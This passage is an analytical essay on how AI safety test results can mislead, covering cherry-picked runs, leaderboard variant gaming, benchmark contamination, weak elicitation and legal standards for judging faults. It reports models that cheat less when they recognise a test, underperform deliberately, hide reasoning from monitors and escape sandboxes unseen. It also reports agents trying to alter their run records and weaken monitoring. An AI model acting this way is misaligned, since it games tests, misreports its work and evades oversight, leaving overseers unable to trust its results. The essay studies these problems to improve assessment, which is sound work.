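If a proof or attestation is valid and covers the grading, an assessor knows that a model with this fingerprint, given these inputs, produced outputs to which this grading program gave this total score. A zero-knowledge proof supports that claim mathematically, while an attestation relies on trust in the chip maker and the site. Neither shows whether the fingerprint belongs to the model customers use, how many other runs the developer discarded, or whether the tasks were suitable.

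Further proofs can largely show which model customers get. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge any answer. The developer must then prove that a model with the published fingerprint could have produced it. Schnabl and colleagues go further and have the enclave sign every answer, together with the model's fingerprint and test score.

A fingerprint of the weights alone, however, could miss a change to the screening programs around a model, which differed among the GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested. A developer can prevent this by also fingerprinting the safeguards, instructions and other software. If the developer proves a score for a version of the model converted to whole numbers but sells the original, the proof applies to a model similar to the product but not identical to it.

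Discarded runs are a problem because each one can have a valid proof. If the model in the 200-task example has an even chance on every task, a developer who runs the test three times and publishes only the lowest score gets below the threshold about 85% of the time, compared with 47% for a single run.

Registering a test in advance makes it harder for a developer to run it many times and report only the best score. Before the run, the developer enters the fingerprints of the model, tasks and grading program in a public log, along with the settings and the number of attempts. Anyone reading the log can then see if a registered test has no result. The assessor can also supply the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in the model's output, after the developer has committed to the model. With exact arithmetic and a fixed seed, every repetition gives the same answers, so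 the developer can't improve the score by repeating the run.

A developer that already has the tasks can still run them in private and register only if it likes the result. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the developer commit to the weights before the assessor chooses the test items. The developer then proves the model's score on those items, which can measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Because the developer sees the items during the test, the assessor needs new ones for the next model, unless the test runs in an enclave. In either case, the assessor controls the tasks and knows how many times the developer has asked to run them.

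No commitment can show that the tasks were suitable, because a developer can register an easy test and prove its score as readily as with a hard one. South and colleagues concede that such a proof "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Like a seal on a ballot box, a fingerprint of the tasks can show that nobody has changed the contents since they were sealed, but not that the right contents went in. Somebody has to read the tasks to find out whether they measure a real danger. If the test is secret, its owner can show it to a second assessor, who can at least use the fingerprint to confirm that the model faced those tasks.

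## Faults that recomputation cannot see

An assessor who recomputes a score works only from the transcripts that the developer hands over, so they will miss any fault that lies elsewhere. The developer may have discarded a worse run, tested a model that it doesn't sell, or used poor tasks. The model may also have recognized the test and behaved better than it usually does. In each case, the grades will still add up to the reported score, and a cryptographic proof of that score will still be valid.

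### The lowest of five runs

A developer can lower its score on a test of dangerous abilities by running the test several times and publishing only the lowest result. In the invented test of 200 tasks, the developer has promised extra safeguards if its model solves at least 100. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each task, the standard error of a single run is about 3.5 percentage points, or 7 tasks.

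If the developer makes five independent runs, the lowest will on average fall 1.16 standard errors below the true rate. (That figure is a standard result for the lowest of five draws from a bell curve, which these scores closely follow.) The expected report is therefore

50% − (1.16 × 3.5%) ≈ 46%.

That is 92 tasks, the score the developer reported in the example. An assessor will find 92 passes in the 200 transcripts and no sign that the developer has 800 more transcripts.

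| Runs made | Average of the lowest score | Chance that the lowest is under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 47% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 72% |
| 5 | 45.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 44.6% | Over 99% |

Selecting runs works best for a model close to the threshold. If the true rate were 55%, a single run would score below 100 tasks about 7% of the time, and the lowest of five would do so about 30% of the time. At 60%, the lowest of five would do so less than 1% of the time. The effect also shrinks if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others. With only 24 uncertain tasks, the lowest of five runs would average about 3 tasks below the usual score instead of 8.

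Staff can bias the published result without intending to deceive anyone. They may reasonably suspect a bug when a score is alarmingly high and run the test again, but accept a reassuring score without checking it. If they rerun the test only when the first score reaches the threshold, and only once, the chance that they publish a score below the threshold rises from 47% to 72%.

Repeating a test is good practice if the developer publishes every result. The average of five runs has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so it estimates the true rate much better than any single score. An assessor needs a log of every run to check how many there were, and the developer could leave that log incomplete unless someone else keeps it.

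### Private entries on a public leaderboard

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that wants a high score. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It scores the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's skill from head-to-head results, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. The method assumes that a model's results are a fair sample of its performance.

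Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on about 2 million votes and found that the published results were sometimes not a fair sample. LMArena had let some developers enter many private variants at once and publish only the score they preferred. From January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on LMArena's vision leaderboard, and none from any academic lab. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

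They also tested how much a developer could gain by entering a model twice and publishing only the better score. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, a gap that luck easily explains, since the margins of error were about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so publishing only the better score would have moved the developer past four rivals.

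The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing between real variants than between repeated runs, because variants differ in substance as well as luck. The same would apply to a developer that tested many variants for dangerous abilities and reported the mildest result, although this would be fair if it released that variant.

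Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but the paper gives conflicting results for them. It reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The live experiment is better evidence, even though it involved only two pairs of entries.

LMArena has since changed its rules. Under the policy it published on May 27, 2025, the public leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. If a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel before a release, LMArena marks the score as provisional until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to publish, from July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone can reproduce it.

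The rule on fresh votes directly addresses selection, because a variant that got lucky in private testing is unlikely to get lucky again. But a developer can avoid the provisional label by testing ten variants or fewer. With margins of error like those in the Cohere experiment, the best of ten identical entries would still average about 16 points too high. Publishing the votes lets anyone recompute a published score, but the problem was the scores that developers chose not to publish. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to set a strict limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time. Under the 2025 policy, every developer can test multiple variants and receives the results privately.

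### Whether the tested model is the released one

Meta's best-known entry also raised the question of whether the ranked model was the one Meta released, similar to the question of whether a candidate is eligible. LMArena ranked Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public as Llama 4 Maverick.

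In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduced and which credited the LMArena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Meta told journalists that it was experimenting with all sorts of versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized ones. But a reader who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking got a different model from the one that was ranked.

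LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head contests. In them, the tuned version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Anyone could have recounted its wins in those contests and confirmed that voters had preferred it, but the count could not show how the released version would do. The released version ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it, according to TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which quoted a user's post putting it in 32nd place.

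A candidate is either eligible or not, but two versions of an AI model can be nearly the same, and their differences may or may not matter to the claim. For example, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An assessor could learn about both from a test of the underlying model's knowledge of biology with the safeguards off, but could learn little about Mythos from a test of how often Fable refuses dangerous requests.

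An assessor therefore has to work out which parts of the system a claim depends on, and then check that those parts are the same in the tested version and the product. A fingerprint makes this comparison easy if the developer took one of the right files. Without one, the assessor has to rely on model names and dates, as LMArena's users did with Maverick. (OpenAI's o3 had also changed between its celebrated mathematics score and its release.)

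### Contaminated tasks and faulty graders

Even when the model is the right one and the developer publishes every run, the test may not measure what its name suggests. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, turned out to have two serious faults.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks taken from public software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and writes a fix. It passes only if the fix passes every one of a set of automated checks that the model has not seen. OpenAI put the set of tasks together in 2024, after finding that an earlier version contained many unfair ones. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to stop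 too. The decision matters for safety claims because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its danger thresholds, relies partly on tracking progress in programming.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve across 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

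| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks insist on details that the description omits | 49 | 35.5% |
| Checks require extra features that the description omits | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| All faults | 82 | 59.4% |

In one task, the checks require a function name that the description never mentions, although a good fix could use a different one. In a second task, the checks cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the description mentions only one of them, so a model that follows the description exactly will fail.

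The 59.4% does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had found difficult. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the test's 500 tasks. If a model could not solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could honestly reach would be about 84%. The best reported score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%.

Some models had seen a test's problems or solutions during training, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it, apparently recalling the release notes.

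To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix or specific wording from the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from its identification number alone.

Overly strict checks lower the score and memorized solutions raise it, so a reader who sees 80.9% can't tell whether the model's real ability is higher or lower, even though every recorded grade follows the rules. An assessor could correct for the strict checks by regrading the stored fixes under a fairer rule, though OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task to decide what was fair. Regrading would not reveal the memorized solutions, because they are still correct.

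For a safety claim, the direction of an error matters more than its size. On a test of dangerous abilities, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the side of caution, while overly strict checks make it look safer. On a test of safeguards, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. A model that has trained on the exact requests in a refusal test may refuse all of them and still comply with similar requests worded differently.

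OpenAI found these faults in a test that it had built and promoted itself, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. Epoch AI, which runs its own version of the test, now marks the benchmark as flawed, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that this version uses only 484 of the 500 tasks. But developers had been reporting scores on the test for 18 months before OpenAI's explanation, and an assessor who recomputed any of them during that time would probably have found nothing wrong. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's checks found some contamination there too, though it was less frequent and less severe.

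### How hard the developer tried

A model that fails a task under test conditions might still succeed with better tools or more time. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look less dangerous than it is, even though the transcripts accurately record its failures.

The number of attempts alone can decide a result. The model in the earlier example always solves 80 of the invented tasks and has an even chance on each of 24 others. With one attempt per task, it averages 92. If one success is enough, it averages 98 with two attempts and 101 with three, which is over the threshold. The model is the same throughout, and an assessor could recompute each of those scores correctly.

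A single attempt often fails to reveal what a model can do. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into a particular computer will nearly always fail a one-attempt test, but in 50 independent attempts it would succeed at least once with a probability of about 92%. Whether a developer should allow 50 attempts in a test depends on the danger being tested for. An intruder can often try again with little effort, but someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may lose weeks over each mistake.

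Better software can matter as much as more attempts. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the harmless ARC-AGI-3 games, but this does not show how much the same changes would raise its score on a dangerous task such as designing a weapon. The results of safeguard tests also depend on effort. The UK's AI Security Institute found that one system for monitoring AI agents missed under 1% of sabotage attempts in a basic test but up to 23% when researchers prepared the attacks better (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*).

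On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer has little to gain from drawing out its model's best performance, just as it has little to gain from searching the failures for missed successes. An assessor could look for weak effort by comparing how the developer ran this test with how it ran its others. If a developer gave its model ten times as much computing time for its advertised scores as for its safety assessment, it should have to explain why.

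It is hard to decide when a developer has done enough elicitation, because there is always another tool or prompt to try and no finite effort can prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer can fairly object that an assessor who keeps demanding more will never accept a safety claim. A more reasonable standard would match the effort to what a plausible attacker could manage, with some allowance for tools built after the release. To apply that standard, the assessor needs a record of what the developer tried. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest flagship model, has a general section on elicitation and further ones for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, which outsiders can use as a starting point.

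### Models that recognize a test

Developers and test designers cause the faults described so far, but the model's own behavior can also mislead. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may hold back on a test of dangerous abilities. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a model fails a task on purpose, the transcript still contains a failure, and an assessor is correct to grade it as one.

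A small experiment from November 2026 suggests how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test environment that gives a model a tempting chance to cheat. In one version, a line added to the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
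|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model, but the newer one had a cheating rate of 7% with the line and nearly five times that without it. A developer that ran only the version with the line could have correctly reported the 7% rate without finding the higher one. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment and an unusually blunt cue, and peralice called the results very tentative. The rate in ordinary use could differ from both figures because a honeypot is designed to tempt the model.

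The same post describes a mistake that nearly hid some of the cheating. Fable 5.2 had cheated very little on a wider set of honeypots, and in the few cases that the grading program marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the program look wrong. peralice looked more closely and found that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the model's code, and that the difference mattered. An assessor who regrades transcripts therefore has to compare what a model did with what it wrote about its work.

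Anthropic has measured how often its models recognize tests, using tools that read some of a model's internal activity. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behavior, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

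The 43% figure does not mean that the model would have misbehaved in 43% of those cases if it had not suspected a test. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behavior. Anthropic permits its models to point out that a situation looks like a test, but asks them to behave as if the consequences may be real. If they did so consistently, recognizing tests would do no harm. To find out whether they do, a developer would have to compare results from the same tests with and without the model's suspicion, much as peralice did in a single environment.

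The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has seen similar signs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives many of the figures. In 96% of runs in one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

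Such remarks are an assessor's easiest evidence that a model has recognized a test. But models can increasingly do without written reasoning. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their work, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results do not show how often models do it unprompted. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching.

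Another AISI test measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what a model can do, without setting off a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, and earlier models in less than 15%. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Undetected escapes come to about 16% of all its runs. Both figures are correct calculations from the same transcripts, so a reader would need to know which one a developer had chosen to report. AISI also tested an early version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

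Recomputation assumes that the stored transcript is what the model actually produced, and one finding calls that assumption into question. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of work inside the company. The agents were open about this in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any of them had succeeded in altering the recorded reasoning. Still, transcripts, like ballot boxes, need protection from the people around them, and they now also need to be stored where the agent can't write to them.

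### Penalties that reached the written reasoning

A mistake in training can weaken the evidence before anyone runs a test. Developers train models partly by reinforcement, in which a grading system rewards some behavior and penalizes the rest. If the system receives only the model's final work, the model has little direct incentive to disguise its reasoning. If the system also receives the reasoning and penalizes any mention of a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

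*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google staff accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

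An assessor who searched the transcripts for openly discussed shortcuts would have confirmed the 61% fall and might well have mistaken it for an improvement in the model's behavior. To notice the problem, the assessor would have needed to count shortcuts in another way, such as by inspecting the finished work, and compare the two counts. Even then, the test transcripts would not have shown what caused the change, because the penalty was in the training system.

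Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) reviews the company's own disclosures. During Claude Mythos Preview's training, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

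Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, does not think these accidents themselves did much damage. Its researchers suspect that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into writing than OpenAI's do, but mainly for reasons other than the accidents. Anthropic also relied little on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report. Redwood is concerned that Anthropic went so long without noticing the accidents, because a future safety claim may rely much more heavily on what a model writes.

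Finding the larger error would have taken little work. Redwood suggests that someone could have inspected 100 random samples of what the reward system received. With reasoning exposed in 8% of episodes, the chance that all 100 would look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood also proposes an automatic check, in which staff change only the reasoning in a stored episode and see whether the reward changes. It estimates that one person could set up a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks. The smaller error, at a rate of 0.01%, would have been much harder to find. A sample of 100 would include it only about 1% of the time, and an inspector would have to read about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

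## Deciding whether a fault defeats a safety claim

A process review of any large test will probably find a fault, such as a crashed tool, unlogged attempts, or a time limit shorter than the developer announced. Someone then has to decide whether the test still gives enough reason to believe the safety claim. If it doesn't, the fault defeats the claim, but this does not show that the model is dangerous.

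A Canadian court hearing an election contest asks whether the fault was serious enough to be an irregularity, and then whether it affected enough votes to put the result in doubt. An assessor can ask both questions about an AI test, but counting the affected results gives a sensible answer only for some faults.

### Counting the affected tasks

In the invented example, the developer reported 92 successes on 200 dangerous tasks and had promised extra safeguards at 100. Suppose this time a recomputation confirms the 92, so the margin is 8. An assessor then finds that a broken tool spoiled some of the attempts the developer scored as failures.

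If the tool spoiled 5 attempts, the claim still stands, because solving all five would have brought the total to only 97. If it spoiled 10, the total could have been as high as 102, and the claim is in doubt. The dividing line is 8, which would bring the total to exactly 100. This is the magic number test with tasks in place of votes, and it suits this kind of fault well because nobody has to guess how a spoiled attempt would have ended.

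An assessor can also apply the test less crudely than a court can. A court may not look at a ballot, so it has to count every affected vote against the winner. An assessor can read the transcripts and see which way each fault points. The broken tool matters only where the model failed. Cheating has the opposite effect, since, as AISI notes about its own cybersecurity tests, it can make a test overstate what a model can do. If the model cheated on 6 of its 92 successes, the honest total is 86 and the claim is safer than before. (The cheating may be worrying for other reasons.)

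The odds can also be calculated. In *Opitz*, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada kept the worst-case assumption partly because nobody had offered evidence for a reliable formula that would preserve the secrecy of the ballot. Test tasks need no such secrecy. The model solved 92 of the 190 unspoiled tasks, or 48%. If it would have done equally well on the 10 spoiled ones, the chance that it would have solved at least 8 is about 4%. The claim is therefore probably right, even though the magic number test puts it in doubt. But this estimate assumes that the spoiled tasks were typical, which may be wrong if the model needed the tool only for the easiest ones.

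Besides the number of affected votes, the *Opitz* majority allowed for irregularities that call the integrity of the whole process into question. If an assessor finds that staff rewrote three transcripts to turn successes into failures, a margin of 8 is not enough to uphold the safety claim, because the other 197 transcripts come from the same staff.

### Faults that touch every task

Suppose the developer stopped every attempt after 2.5 million tokens, and the assessor thinks a serious attacker would allow many more. The limit applied to all 200 tasks, so any of the 108 failures might have been a success without it. If the assessor counts every failure that might have changed, 108 far exceeds the margin of 8 and the claim is defeated. But the same count would defeat the claim for a model that had solved only 3 tasks, with 197 affected failures against a margin of 97. A developer could always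 have tried harder, so this method would defeat every claim. The assessor therefore has to estimate how many results the fault actually changed.

One such estimate comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which describes tests of models at budgets from low to very high. On AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Applied to the invented test, that gives

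92 + (8% × 200) = 92 + 16 = 108.

The model would be over the threshold, so the claim fails. The estimate is rough, but even if it were double the true figure, the total would still reach 100. For a model that had solved 40 tasks, the same correction would bring the total to 56, and the claim would still hold by a wide margin.

The 8% figure does not apply to every subject. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so a low limit would not have hidden any improvement. On two software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. If that means a quarter more successes, 92 successes would become 115. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

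An estimate also goes out of date. AISI found larger gains in newer models than in older ones on a set of private cybersecurity tasks, so a correction based on last year's models is probably too small for this year's. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. An assessor who finds weak elicitation should not start by assuming that its effect was small.

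A fixed token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more computing a model needs to do it. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the long tasks are the most dangerous ones, counting every task equally understates the fault.

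The stored transcripts can help because they show how many tokens each success took. If nearly all 92 successes came early, a higher token limit would probably have added little. If the score was still rising near the limit, AISI would treat it as a lower bound.

Test recognition is harder to quantify, and any real figure would be difficult to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognize the test and deliberately fail throughout. A dangerous model would then produce a low score at least 20% of the time. Even if a harmless model always scores low, a low score can reduce the odds of danger by a factor of five at most, whether the test has 200 tasks or 20,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that if one choice by the model governs everything the tester observes, more results cannot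 remove that limit. Unless the developer can show that the chance is small, the safety claim needs evidence other than the score.

Kaur's approach also suggests asking how likely the test was to expose a dangerous model, rather than how many tasks a fault affected. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign elicits harmful behavior from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, of what they were. A fixed list of prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand behavior would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Suppose weak elicitation lowers the 90% to 30%. Finding nothing then reduces the odds only to 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 78%, of what they were. Most of the evidence is lost, even though nobody can identify a task that the fault spoiled. The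 assessor could estimate the detection rate by running the same procedure on a model already known to have the ability.

### Departures from the announced plan

Suppose the developer published a test plan in advance and then did not follow it exactly. Under a strict approach, like the one some Canadian courts took before *Opitz*, any departure defeats the claim. Under a substantive approach, only a departure that could hide danger defeats it.

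| What staff changed | Strict approach | Substantive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled the token limit | Claim falls | Claim stands, since more tokens would tend to reveal danger |
| Replaced a failed server with an identical one | Claim falls | Claim stands |
| Allowed one attempt per task instead of three | Claim falls | Claim falls unless the margin covers the difference |
| Tested a version from two weeks before release | Claim falls | Depends on what changed in those two weeks |

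The strict approach is simple to apply, because the assessor only has to compare the plan with the log. It also guards against bias, since a developer has a strong incentive to argue that its departures were harmless and makes that argument after seeing the score. Kaur points to medicine, where early drug approvals relied on the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, the field came to require preregistered trials large enough to detect the relevant effects.

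But the strict approach also discourages improvements. Staff who noticed halfway through that the token limit was too low would have to leave it alone or lose the claim. The approach rewards vague plans too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that its elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The review gives the developer 75% for matching its effort to that of attackers, but asks for specifics such as the computing power it would use for fine-tuning (further training on the ability in question). An assessor would struggle to prove that the developer had broken that promise. A developer that promised only a serious effort could do very little and keep its claim, while one that promised 50 million tokens per task would lose its claim if it delivered 49 million.

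The substantive approach is therefore the better way to decide whether a fault defeats a safety claim. The version given here requires less proof from the challenger than *Opitz* did and is closer to the dissent's standard, under which a fault is enough if it could have affected the result. That standard suits AI tests better because an assessor can seldom prove what a model would have done under other conditions. A strict rule is still useful for disclosure, because a developer that has to report every departure cannot decide for itself which ones matter.

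### Missing records and known errors

In *Opitz*, 41 missing certificates mostly hurt the candidate who was challenging the result. Suppose an AI developer has lost the transcripts of 12 of its 108 failures. If the assessor had to prove that 8 of them were successes to defeat the claim, the developer would be better off losing an embarrassing transcript than keeping it. Only the developer can preserve these records, so a fairer rule counts each missing failure as a possible success. Under that rule, losing 12 transcripts puts the claim in doubt, but losing five does not. The developer could still rely on other evidence, as the winner did in *Opitz*. If the target computer's own log shows that nobody broke in, the missing transcript matters much less.

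The Terrebonne ruling that an honest mistake can be an irregularity applies easily to AI tests, since a mistyped setting can hide an ability just as well as one changed deliberately. Intent does affect how far the assessor can trust the rest of the evidence. If a wrong setting on 10 tasks was an honest mistake, the assessor can limit the doubt to those 10, but if it was deliberate, the assessor has to consider what else staff changed.

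A developer should be treated more harshly for an error it knew about and left alone than for one it missed. Suppose staff learned two days after the run that the tool had been broken, and published the 92 anyway. The score is no less accurate than if they had never noticed, but they could have removed the doubt by repeating 10 attempts. In Terrebonne, as Lee explains, the majority put the responsibility on the agency that knew of its own error and could have fixed it. By the same reasoning, a developer that overlooked the broken tool could fairly rely on the estimate that the claim had only a 4% chance of being wrong, but one that knew about it should be judged by the worst-case count of 102.

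### Who has to prove what

The applicant in a Canadian election contest carries the burden of proof throughout. In *Opitz*, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada relied on the wording of the Act, which allows a court to annul an election only if the grounds "are established". The dissenting judges agreed that the applicant carries the burden and, according to a commentary on the ruling, referred to a "presumption of regularity" in elections.

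Elections earn that presumption partly because officials work in public. The majority pointed out that other officials, the candidates' representatives and voters can all watch what happens at a polling station. An AI developer usually tests its model in private, keeps the records and benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so there is little reason to presume that such a test was regular.

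But reversing the burden of proof would go too far, because no developer can prove that its model lacks an ability. Kaur calculates that when a behavior is rare, failing to observe it gives almost no evidence about whether some method could produce it, no matter how many trials the developer runs.

The approach in *Opitz* is a workable compromise. Once the applicant has evidence from which a court could find an irregularity, the winner risks losing the disputed votes unless there is evidence to support them. For an AI test, the assessor would have to identify a particular fault and explain how it could have hidden danger. The developer would then have to show, from its records or a new test, that the effect was smaller than the margin. The assessor could shift the burden with a log showing that 30 of the 108 failures ended at the token limit, but not with a complaint that the developer might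 have tried harder.

The parties also need to know how sure the developer must be. Courts in election contests use the balance of probabilities, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. The developer's claim would easily meet that standard with 10 spoiled tasks and an estimated 96% chance that the total was still below 100. But a 4% chance of error may be too high if the threshold concerns help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Whoever sets the threshold should choose the standard of proof at the same time, because once the score is known, each side can tell which standard favors it.

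### Fair procedures and true results

The political philosopher John Rawls, in section 14 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), drew a distinction that explains why the Canadian tests fit AI claims only partly. In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the right outcome, and any outcome of a fair procedure is fair. Rawls's example is gambling, where the players' final winnings are fair if the bets are fair and nobody cheats. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a separate standard, but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only people who committed the crime, but even a properly run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

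An election is mostly like the gambling case. Terrebonne has no rightful member of Parliament apart from the person its voters elect. If a storm keeps some of a candidate's supporters at home and the opponent wins, the result stands as long as officials ran the vote properly. Rawls adds that in the pure case people must actually carry out the procedure; it is not enough that a fair procedure could have produced the result. That is a good reason for a court to order a new vote instead of estimating who would have won. The comparison is imperfect because some facts, such as whether a voter was a citizen, do not depend on the procedure. The *Opitz* majority relied on such facts, while the dissenting judges, who treated registration as part of entitlement to vote, were closer to the pure view.

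A safety test is more like a criminal trial than an election, because a model has its abilities whether or not anyone tested it fairly. A faulty test can lead to a true claim, just as an unfair trial can convict a guilty person. The procedure therefore matters mainly as a source of evidence, which weakens the case for the strict approach.

It also means that a clean process review proves less than a clean election contest. A properly run election settles who won, but an assessor may still know very little about a model's safety after a properly run test. Kaur considers a test of 520 harmful prompts in which the model gives no harmful answer. If someone had thought the model's harm rate was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that, the clean result would lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and half of 1%, that chance would fall to about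 7%. The assessor therefore has to ask how much the test could have shown, even after finding no fault in how the developer ran it.

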